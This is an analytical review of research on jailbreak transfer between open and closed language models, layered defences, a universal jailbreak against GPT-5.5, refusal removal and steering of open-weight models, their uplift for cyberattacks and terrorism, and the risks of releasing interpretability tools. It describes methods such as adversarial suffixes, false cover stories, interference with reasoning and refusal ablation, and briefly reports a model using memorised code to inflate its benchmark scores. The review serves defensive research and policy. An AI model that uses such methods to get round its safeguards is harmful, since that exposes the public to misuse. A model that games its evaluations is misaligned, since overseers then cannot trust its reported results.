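Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect on a much larger scale. They used 100 harmful requests and four open models with 1–13 billion weights. For each model, they created 100 suffixes per request, or 10,000 in total, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. They measured how far each suffix moved the model's activations away from refusal:

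push = reading along the refusal direction without the suffix − reading with the suffix

If a request has a reading of 7 on its own and 2 with a suffix, the push is 5. Suffixes with a larger push were more likely to succeed in all four models. When the push was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were 3.6 times as high in Llama 3.2 1B and about 35 times as high in Llama 2 7B. Similarity in meaning between two requests poorly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other.

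Suffixes also moved the activations in directions unrelated to refusal. When the researchers analysed all the factors together, larger movements in these directions were associated with more success in two models and less in the other two. The push away from refusal predicted success more consistently.

Ball and colleagues tested whether the push causes success by creating suffixes designed to produce a stronger push. The success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to at most 2.1%. This increase supports a causal role for the push, although nearly all attempts still failed.

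Most of these results concern transfer between requests to the same model. The researchers tested transfer between models only with Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Suffixes made on Llama, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Successes on Llama were so rare that the researchers could not identify what predicted them. This suggests that attacks transfer less easily from a weakly protected open model to a well-protected closed one than in the opposite direction, but the study did not include a closed model.

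### Why similar models share weaknesses

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) covers a wider range of models and attacks. The researchers used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5–70 billion weights. Pairing each model as the source with each of the other 19 as the target gives 380 pairs. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 adversarial inputs. The strategies included role play, persuasion and disguised text as well as suffixes.

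Each model responded to every input 10 times, and the researchers scored the replies from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT method. They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score on the source model. They counted a jailbreak as successful on the target model if at least one of the 10 replies scored 0.5 or more. For nearly one in five inputs, the scores covered the whole range, so a test with only one reply could easily have missed a working jailbreak.

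To measure how similar two models were, the researchers gave both of them the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they identified the 100 others with the closest activations. In one model, for example, a prompt about baking bread might have prompts about yeast and pizza dough among its neighbours. Two models are similar if prompts tend to have the same neighbours in both:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in at least one

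Suppose two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt. For each prompt, 50 neighbours then appear in both models and 150 appear in at least one, so the similarity is 50 / 150 = 0.33. In practice, the similarity was rarely above 0.5. Because all the prompts are harmless, the measure does not depend on how the models refuse.

Jailbreaks that were strong on the source model were more likely to succeed on the target, and strength predicted success more reliably when the models were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. The relationship was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

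In this comparison, Angell and colleagues measured how well an input's strength on the source model separated the inputs that succeeded on the target from those that failed. Transfer can therefore be "strong" even when most jailbreaks fail on the target. If only 20 of the 10,329 inputs succeeded on the target, but they were the 20 strongest on the source, the pair would get a perfect score even though 99.8% of the inputs failed.

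None of the targets was a closed commercial model. The paper once describes its models as "open-weight and black-box", but its full list contains only open ones. An outsider could not calculate the similarity between an open model and a closed one, because the measure requires activations from both.

Angell and colleagues also found that jailbreaks transferred better after the source model was trained to imitate the target's answers to harmless requests. A developer that monitors only for harmful requests could therefore miss an attacker preparing a jailbreak this way.

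They conclude that jailbreaks exploit how models represent text in general, as well as gaps in refusal training. If they are right, better refusal training alone will not prevent transfer, and developers will also need safeguards outside the model.

### Early claims and later doubts

The belief that jailbreaks transfer easily from open models to closed ones comes in large part from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which reported that suffixes developed on open models also worked on closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude. The result suggested that someone with modest computing power could create one attack that worked on almost any model.

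Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated part of this work in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They scored the results more strictly, using a classifier that detects harmful content, whereas the 2023 study had searched replies for refusal phrases. They also subtracted the share of requests that each model answered without a suffix, because otherwise a suffix that did nothing would appear to succeed 20% of the time on a model that already answered 20% of the requests.

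The suffixes transferred inconsistently. They had some effect on models such as Guanaco 7B, but the average effect was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B did not transfer even to the larger Llama 2 13B. The search for suffixes was also unreliable. The researchers developed three suffixes on these two Llama models together, and two of the three produced no harmful answers from either model.

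How developers had trained the models seemed to affect how easily suffixes broke them. The Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models had learned from preferences, which made them more likely to give the better of two possible answers. Other models had learned to refuse by imitating example answers, and suffixes broke these much more easily.

The difference was hard to see in ordinary safety tests. One model trained by imitation gave harmful answers to 2.1% of direct requests, close to Starling's 1.0%. A developer who measured only direct requests could mistake a fragile model for a robust one.

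#### What happened with GPT-4

Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They did not draw firm conclusions from either result, because OpenAI might have patched its models against known suffixes without announcing it, and outsiders could not see the filters and system prompts around the models.

The low result for GPT-4 therefore has at least two possible explanations. The original claim may have been too strong, or it may have been accurate in 2023 and OpenAI may have fixed the problem afterwards. An open model does not have this ambiguity, because researchers can repeat the test on exactly the same weights.

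Meade and colleagues claimed only that this kind of search does not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none can exist. They gave the journal version of their study a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), and described the suffixes in its abstract as "not consistently transferable".

The failure to transfer between the two Llama 2 models can be consistent with the finding that similar models share weaknesses, because the two studies tested different things. Meade and colleagues used only suffixes and measured how often they worked, while Angell and colleagues used many kinds of jailbreak and measured how well success on one model predicted success on another. A suffix may depend on details of a particular model that don't affect whether a persuasive story works.

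### A test on nine closed models

More recent evidence on closed models comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, which appeared in November 2026. They developed jailbreak prompts on one open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, and tried them on 45 other models, nine of them closed. Each test used 169 prompts that covered different kinds of harm, subjects and types of attack. A separate model judged whether each reply was unsafe. These are the results for the closed models, with some open ones for comparison:

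| Target model | Weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B (lowest open model) | Open | 24.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 24.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 36.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 39.2% |
| Median of the 36 open models | Open | about 44% |
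| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 47.5% |
| OpenChat 3.6 8B (highest open model) | Open | 67.7% |

Anthropic's models had the lowest rates as a group, followed by OpenAI's, and the Gemini models were in the middle of the range. But closed and open models overlapped considerably, so private weights alone do not make a model resistant to jailbreaks. Eight open models had lower rates than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate than 19 of the 36 open models.

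With 169 prompts, a rate of about 30% has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is much too large to be due to chance, but the order of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o could easily change in another test.

#### How much the open model contributed

Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave an unsafe reply to about one prompt in six. However, refining the prompts on Qwen, an open model, may not explain all of these successes, because the prompts were already jailbreaks. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the original prompts succeeded 21.4% of the time and the refined ones 41.2%. Wu and colleagues did not report how often the original prompts succeeded on the closed models, where many might have worked without refinement.

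Each rate in the table is an average for two sets of refined prompts. One set was generally more effective when developed and tested on the same model, but it transferred less well to every target, possibly because it fitted Qwen too closely. So although a strong jailbreak is more likely to transfer than a weak one, making it as strong as possible on one model may make it less likely to work on others.

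The study also shows how an attack can be less effective without access to a model's internals. The search first produced numerical inputs that did not correspond exactly to any words. The researchers had to convert these into text to use them on a chat service, and in a separate check this conversion reduced the average success rate from 37.1% to 30.3%.

#### Why the rates differed

Wu and colleagues suggested possible reasons for the lower rates on some closed models, including the models' size, their training and the filters around them, but did not test these separately. If a filter blocked a prompt before it reached Claude, the result is weak evidence about Claude's own refusal training.

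The judge also decided only whether a reply was unsafe, not whether it would help someone cause harm. The comparison of scoring methods for jailbreaks showed that the share of useful replies can be much smaller. The newest closed models in the study were about a year old when it appeared, so the rates may not apply to their successors.

### How layers of defence combine

An attack on a closed model may have to get past filters too. Suppose a set of jailbreak prompts gets past a model 30% of the time and past a filter 5% of the time. If the two are independent, the prompts get past both 1.5% of the time:

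0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015

Adding the filter would make successful attacks 20 times rarer.

But the model and the filter may not be independent, so their separate success rates don't determine how often an attack gets past both. Imagine 1,000 prompts, of which 300 (30%) get past the model and 50 (5%) get past the filter. If the two are independent, about 15 prompts (1.5%) get past both. If all 50 prompts that get past the filter also get past the model, the combined success rate is 5%. If none of them do, it is zero.

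The model and the filter are likely to fail together if they have the same weaknesses. For example, both may fail to recognise a harmful request in a less common language. Many filters are themselves language models, and a filter based on the model it protects would probably misread some of the same prompts. If Angell and colleagues' results also apply to filters, a developer might do better with a filter that represents text quite differently from the main model.

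The model and the filter can also fail on different prompts, which helps the defender. An adversarial suffix may stop a model from refusing but look so unlike normal writing that a simple filter catches it. If so, fewer than 1.5% of attacks would get past both. Meade and colleagues note that several proposed defences use this weakness.

#### Practice and repeated attempts

A figure such as 1.5% describes a whole set of prompts, but an attacker who finds one prompt that gets past every layer can keep using it and share it with others.

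Repeated attempts add up here too. If 100 different prompts each have an independent 1.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 78%. Limits on the number of requests and bans for suspicious accounts are therefore important parts of the defence.

An open model lets an attacker practise without these limits, but it does not include the closed developer's private filters. The attacker has to send a prompt to the real service to find out whether it gets past those filters, and failed attempts there leave a record. The developer's advantage is smaller if the filter is a model whose weights anyone can download, because the attacker can practise on that too.

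According to Angell and colleagues, another benefit of filters outside the model is that a developer can audit and upgrade them separately. If a jailbreak starts to spread, the developer may be able to block it without retraining the model. But a filter can't be too strict, or it will block too many harmless requests.

### The universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5

A single attack can defeat several layers of defence. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date" (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute then found a universal jailbreak that got prohibited answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The jailbreak took six hours to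 develop (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*).

In the GPT-5.5 test, "universal" means that one jailbreak worked for many different requests to the same system, while in the debate about suffixes it means that one suffix works on many different models. The GPT-5.5 result is not evidence of transfer, because neither account indicates that the testers developed the jailbreak on an open model.

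Calculations like the one above give developers only limited reassurance. The 1.5% figure assumes that each layer independently stops most attacks, but the testers found one method that defeated the whole system on every request they tried. A low average success rate is little comfort if a skilled person can find such a method in a working day.

The model's strength makes this more serious. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level cybersecurity tasks on average, more than any other model in the comparison, and completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, but someone who bypasses the safeguards of a leading closed model may still get more help than they would from an abliterated open model that is several months behind.

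According to Digital Watch, OpenAI updated the safeguards on its service after the test, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version stopped the jailbreak.

The testers were experts, and an ordinary user might need longer or lose their account first. But other models probably have the same weakness. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

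### What researchers have not yet measured

None of these studies measured how much easier open models make it to attack closed ones. To find out, researchers could give two teams the same time and the same access to a closed service, but let only one study the internals of open models. If both teams succeeded equally often, the open models would have contributed little. The six-hour attack on GPT-5.5 suggests that experts may not need help from open models, but less skilled attackers might benefit more.

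It is also unclear whether research on refusal directions helps people attack current closed models. Ball and colleagues linked these directions to transfer, but only between two small open models. Wu and colleagues tested closed models but did not measure what happened inside them. These experiments have not yet shown that knowing where an open model represents refusal makes a jailbreak more likely to work on Claude or GPT.

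Developers of closed models could fill some of these gaps. They can access their own models' activations, so they could measure how similar their models are to popular open ones and check whether jailbreaks from the most similar models transfer best. They could run the same prompts with and without refinement on an open model. They could also repeat these tests when they release a new model, so that outsiders don't have to rely on results for older ones.

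Their records could also show whether the filter or the model stopped each attack. In the invented example, a combined success rate of about 1.5% would suggest the two layers fail independently. A rate of 5% would mean the model's refusal training stopped none of the prompts that got past the filter.

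## How much modified open models add to what attackers can do

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the modified model can do more than the attacker's other options. Those include searching the web, using the same model as its developer published it, and getting around the safeguards on a closed model. How much the modified model adds depends on which of these it is compared with.

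Suppose an attacker has 100 tasks to do and could complete this many with each option:

| What the attacker uses | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Web search | 20 |
| An open model as published | 50 |
| The same model with its refusals removed | 60 |
| A closed model, after getting around its safeguards | 65 |

The modified model adds 40 tasks to what attackers can do with web search. The published model already adds 30 of these, so removing its refusals adds only 10. If stricter refusal training had limited the published model to 25 tasks in total, 5 more than with web search, removing refusals would account for 35 of the 40. Weak refusal training therefore makes removal look less important, even though it doesn't make the model any safer.

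Researchers have mostly measured one or two of these rows at a time, using different models and tasks, so it is hard to fill in the whole table for any real kind of attack.

### A pilot test on terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, compared AI models to web search in a pilot study published in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 23 open-weight and four closed models. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse it had listed.

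To estimate uplift, the testers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time, then graded how much the model's answer added. About a third of all responses went beyond the search results and gave real help with weapons or with plans for mass killings. Fifteen of the models gave at least one such answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and nine gave accurate content that someone could act on.

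The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered anyway. Counting those warnings as refusals would give a refusal rate of 72%.

Models complied with 17% of requests that gave an openly harmful purpose, and with 42% when requests with the same technical content mentioned research instead. Compliance also depended on the subject: models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation, thinks developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask.

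Two of the 27 models were copies whose safety training other people had removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, while across all the models only 43% of responses were anything other than a full refusal. The two compliance rates measure willingness to answer, not accuracy.

Each test was a single text question and answer, with no jailbreak, follow-up or second attempt, so Hadley regards all the figures as lower bounds. This is reasonable for the requests tested, since a persistent user would presumably get more answers. It is less certain for terrorist misuse in general, because the other 126 kinds could have higher or lower rates. A determined person could also search the web for longer than the comparison allowed, which would reduce the uplift.

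The published versions of open models were not consistently less safe than closed ones. Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, were the safest in the pilot, and the Chinese model MiniMax came close behind. But anyone can remove Falcon3's refusals by editing its weights, which only Anthropic can do with Claude.

### How far open models trail in cyberattacks

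Government institutes have tested models more thoroughly for cyberattacks than for terrorism. AISI estimates from two kinds of test that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. The 7-month figure comes from the simulated attack on a company network, which requires a model to carry out a long plan. AISI treats the simulation as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns that the estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large improvement that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026.

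The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. It used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, and a collection of difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores:

| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
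| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable at cyberattacks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI tested the closed models without their external filters, so the scores compare what the models can do. An ordinary customer trying to misuse a closed model might get much less help from it.

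The British and American institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

The difference was larger for the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the leading closed models averaged 20. An average score can hide such a difference because a model earns partial credit for earlier steps that may be of little use to an attacker on their own.

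UK AISI / CAISI (2026) conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help if someone directs it and gives it initial access to the network. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the target. An attacker on a real network might have no such route, and a failed attempt could alert the defenders.

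### GLM-5.3 and the size of the gap

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after a two-week delay. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Estimates differ on how far GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that CAISI put it about four months behind. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found it level with the best closed models of 6–7 months earlier.

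In a comparison by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, GLM-5.3 looked close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to trusted defenders because of its cyber abilities. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Z.AI had reported a much larger gap on the same benchmark, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and so did CAISI:

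| Who ran ExploitBench | What the score measures | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Overall score | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| Anthropic | Complete attacks per attempt | 12.2% | 13.7% (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The scoring explains some of the disagreement, but the choice of closed model probably matters more. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before Z.AI introduced GLM-5.3. A model that trails the best US models by four months should be roughly level with Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's result and CAISI's estimate are consistent. A reader who saw only Anthropic's comparison might wrongly conclude that the gap had closed.

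Anthropic's second test used 100 tasks that involved taking control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Anthropic thinks GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold, although a 4% success rate is limited evidence of that.

Anthropic's staff also used GLM-5.3 on realistic targets. One researcher had it look for flaws in a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack, and Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. In another session, a smaller version of the model built an attack from a known Chrome flaw with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

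The researchers in these sessions knew which targets to choose and could judge whether the model was making progress, so the sessions show how much time the model can save an expert but not what a novice could do with it.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and would benefit if customers or governments came to distrust GLM-5.3, but other testers also found the model unusually capable. The AI security company Irregular had the published version attempt 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trailed the leading models.

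Irregular also found that memorization may inflate some cyber scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model drew on code it reproduced from memory. A model that has memorized the original program can compare it with the altered one, but this would not help an attacker look for flaws in software that was not in the model's training data. Closed models did this too, so their scores may also be inflated. Memorization does not explain the three completed attacks, which took place in simulated networks.

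### What removing refusal adds

Most of these tests used versions of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 that still had their refusal training, but this hardly hindered the testers. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attacks, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 help explain this. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. When CAISI gave it ten attack-building tasks with no openly malicious purpose, it never refused. Many of these tasks are also part of legitimate security work, so training the model to refuse them would block defenders too.

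Anthropic tried three ways around GLM-5.3's safeguards in a simulated setting, with 50 attempts for each:

| Way around the safeguards | Access needed | GLM-5.3 complied |
|---|---|---|
| A false cover story | Sending text | 64% |
| Interfering with the model's reasoning | Control over how the model runs | 92% |
| Removing its refusals | The weights | 100% |

On these figures, removing refusals added 36 percentage points to what an attacker could get by lying to the model. Even this may overstate the difference for a patient attacker. If each attempt with the cover story had an independent 64% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 87% of the time:

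1 − 0.36² = 0.87

Removing the safeguards made a much larger difference when the request was openly harmful. GLM-5.3 normally refused more than 90% of such requests, but Anthropic's modified copy refused only 2–12%. Attackers therefore gain much more from a modified model if they cannot think of a convincing way to disguise the purpose of a cyberattack. A modified model may also give better answers than a jailbroken one, since CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed.

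None of the three approaches worked against Claude with its safeguards in place. This is limited evidence that the safeguards are strong, because an outside customer cannot edit Claude's weights or interfere with its reasoning through Anthropic's service. Anthropic could test only the cover story in the same way on both models. The attack on GPT-5.5 also showed that a skilled team can sometimes defeat a leading closed model's safeguards.

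#### Outside cybersecurity

For cyberattacks, then, weak safeguards in the published models add more risk than removing refusal does. Removing refusal matters more where refusal training is stricter. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, was useless to an attacker on one set of questions about biological threats until the company trained away its refusals.

GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but many more than the US ones. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so the replies may not have been accurate enough to help anyone. CAISI also did not test copies with their refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse.

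In the terrorism pilot, both causes seem to matter. Mentioning research raised compliance by 25 percentage points without any change to the models. The two modified models complied even more often, but a fair estimate of what removing the safeguards added would compare each model with its original on the same requests.

#### The cost for a very large model

Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Both figures are far higher than the few dollars that Arditi and colleagues reported for a model with 70 billion weights, and giving a model a cover story costs nothing. But most attackers would not have to pay for this, because other people had put modified versions online within days of the model's release.

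An attacker still needs data-centre hardware to run the model, and Vonk describes the cost of renting it as the remaining obstacle. Anthropic's modified copy did no worse than the original on a test of science questions, although such tests can miss damage that matters in long tasks.

### Evidence from real attacks

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objects in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 2026) that there is little public evidence of serious attacks. Simulations can show that a model can do something harmful, but not that criminals want to use it or would be less effective without it.

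Earlier reporting gives this objection some support. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that most AI-made attack code and malware found in real use was not very good, and that attackers' skills lagged behind their ambitions. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models. If skilled attackers can also find them, the models may mainly help them work faster.

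Both articles date from June, before GLM-5.3 existed, and Lambert was writing less than two months after Z.AI published the model's weights. Investigators may need longer than that to discover an attack and learn how the attacker did it. The lack of evidence is therefore more informative about older open models than about the newest one.

Misuse of an open model is also harder to observe. Anthropic has used records from its own service to describe how criminals and spies used Claude, but nobody keeps equivalent records for a model running on a private machine. Victims would still notice a major attack, but they might never learn whether the attacker had used a model, or which one.

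In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects private models to matter because they can help with many parts of a criminal operation. He thinks no single task holds back most cybercrime. One person might direct a team of AI agents through the stages of a break-in and check on them only occasionally. If he is right, testing how well a model builds attack code measures only part of the uplift, and criminals could benefit from open models that are mediocre at that task.

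#### Terrorists' use of AI

Glazzard and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of predictions about terrorists' use of AI for similar reasons. They argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that many predictions are based on worst-case reasoning instead of observed use. Terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, simple and easy to adapt.

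Hadley accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks a capable modified model on private hardware fits that description closely, and that a terrorist would also benefit because no provider could log requests or close an account. His argument is more convincing for small models than for GLM-5.3, which needs hardware that fills part of a data centre and is neither cheap nor simple. A small model is easier to run but may offer less help.

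Hadley also objects to judging uplift by whether a model reveals one decisive piece of information. A person radicalising alone may talk to a model for weeks, and it could help them choose a target, correct a mistake or overcome a hesitation. These replies would count for little in tests that score single answers, including Hadley's own pilot, because none would look very dangerous on its own.

His organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI provided operational help. They involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. This is evidence that some attackers do use AI and that the danger is not purely hypothetical. But the count covers AI tools in general, not only modified open models, and an attacker who used a chatbot might have killed just as many people without it. Arrests and prosecutions also lag behind events by months or years, so the record may overstate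 or understate current use.

### What defenders gain

Open models with strong cyber abilities also help defenders. Z.AI credits its GLM models with finding flaws in 269 open-source projects. Low prices help the many projects that have little money for security, but they help attackers as well. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run of its simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

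Developers can also help defenders without publishing a model's weights. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of restricted access to Mythos Preview, trusted organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The disadvantage is that Anthropic chose who could take part, whereas open weights are available to everyone, including small companies and volunteers.

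A column in Lawfare argues that governments cannot keep dangerous models away from criminals. It predicts that people will eventually run models as capable as Mythos on their own desktop computers, and recommends that governments concentrate on improving the security of public and private computer systems. Better security would protect against attackers whichever model they used, but improving it is slow, and AISI estimates that defenders may have only months to do it.

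Defenders seem to gain little from removing refusals. The published GLM and Kimi models already attempted nearly all the technical security work that testers gave them, so most defenders could use them as they are. Modified copies would mainly help with tasks that look malicious, such as imitating a criminal in an authorised exercise. Even then, the published models might do some of these tasks if the user truthfully explained the exercise.

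## Whether interpretability tools and findings should be held back

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Arditi and colleagues set out to understand refusal, and their paper also showed how to remove it. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether researchers should keep some of this work private. The answer may depend on what they publish:

| What someone publishes | What it adds for attackers | What it adds for defenders |
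|---|---|---|
| A scientific finding, such as that one direction can control refusal | An idea to try on any open-weight model | A weakness to test for and repair |
| General software for reading and changing activations | Less programming | Less programming for audits and monitoring |
| Sparse autoencoders trained for a named model | A catalogue of that model's features, perhaps including some that support refusal | The same catalogue, without the cost of training |
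| Software made to remove refusal | A modified model without the need for expertise | A quick way to test a defence |

A finding can apply to many models, including future ones, whereas an autoencoder works only with the model whose activations it was trained to reconstruct, or with a closely related one.

Software that removes refusal helps people without technical skills most. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the US broadcaster NPR that removing refusal used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but that anyone with internet access and a roughly $400 laptop can now do it. Alice also found a cybercrime forum user recommending one such tool to someone who wanted AI to make scam calls.

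### What Google DeepMind released

In August 2024, two months after the refusal paper, Google DeepMind published a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote that their main goal was to help other researchers understand models and make them safer. They listed problems the autoencoders might help solve, including detecting or fixing jailbreaks and finding new ones. Developers look for new jailbreaks to fix them, but attackers could also use the autoencoders to find jailbreaks.

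The two projects had people in common. Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers and compiled the list of problems, and Oscar Obeso, another author of the refusal paper, tested the autoencoders before release. So at least some of the people involved knew that studying a model's internals could lead to an attack.

Google DeepMind released a successor on December 19, 2025, which its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presents as an open set of tools to accelerate safety research. It covers every layer of the base and chat versions of the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion weights. The licence lets anyone reuse the autoencoders if they give credit. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public demonstration, lets people explore safety-relevant features in the largest model.

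The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) again lists both fixing jailbreaks and finding new ones as possible uses. Neither the paper nor the Google DeepMind research team's post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, discusses misuse. The company may have considered the risk privately, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

The post also says the team has given lower priority to basic research on tools like sparse autoencoders. This suggests the tools have been less useful than the team hoped, in which case attackers may not gain much from them either.

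Autoencoders also come from sources other than Google. Joad and colleagues used Google's autoencoders to study refusal in Gemma and an independent set to study it in Llama 3.1 8B. Arditi appears to have published the Llama set himself, since it comes from an account with the name he uses for his code.

### Whether attackers need the autoencoders

Withholding Gemma Scope could not have prevented Arditi and colleagues' result, because they published before it existed and did not use a sparse autoencoder.

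Later studies also removed refusal without autoencoders. Joad and colleagues found no public autoencoder for the exact version of Qwen 7B they studied, yet ablation reversed a larger share of refusals in that model than in Gemma or Llama, for which autoencoders were available.

The *Breaking Bad* audit of newer models did not use autoencoders either. Agarwal and colleagues instead used two steering methods that start from a chosen concept. They consider methods that build an explanation from a model's small components often impractical for large models.

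OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resisted both methods in that audit, so it seemed that removing its safeguards might require a more detailed map of its internal representations. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later steered four families of open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, with what they call a "known recipe". They tested the models as agents on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks. The unaltered models refused 29–85% of the tasks, and the steered ones refused 0–3%. Harmful task completion reached 73% in the steered gpt-oss-120b.

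The steered models largely kept their general knowledge and ability to use software tools. The two studies used different tests, so their results do not contradict each other. But the later one shows that a model can resist two kinds of steering and still be vulnerable to a method that attackers already know.

Cost is another reason for attackers to do without autoencoders. McDougall and colleagues note that a comprehensive set is expensive to train compared with simpler techniques such as steering vectors. Attackers can avoid that expense by using published autoencoders, but those who only want to switch refusal off can usually use a simpler technique.

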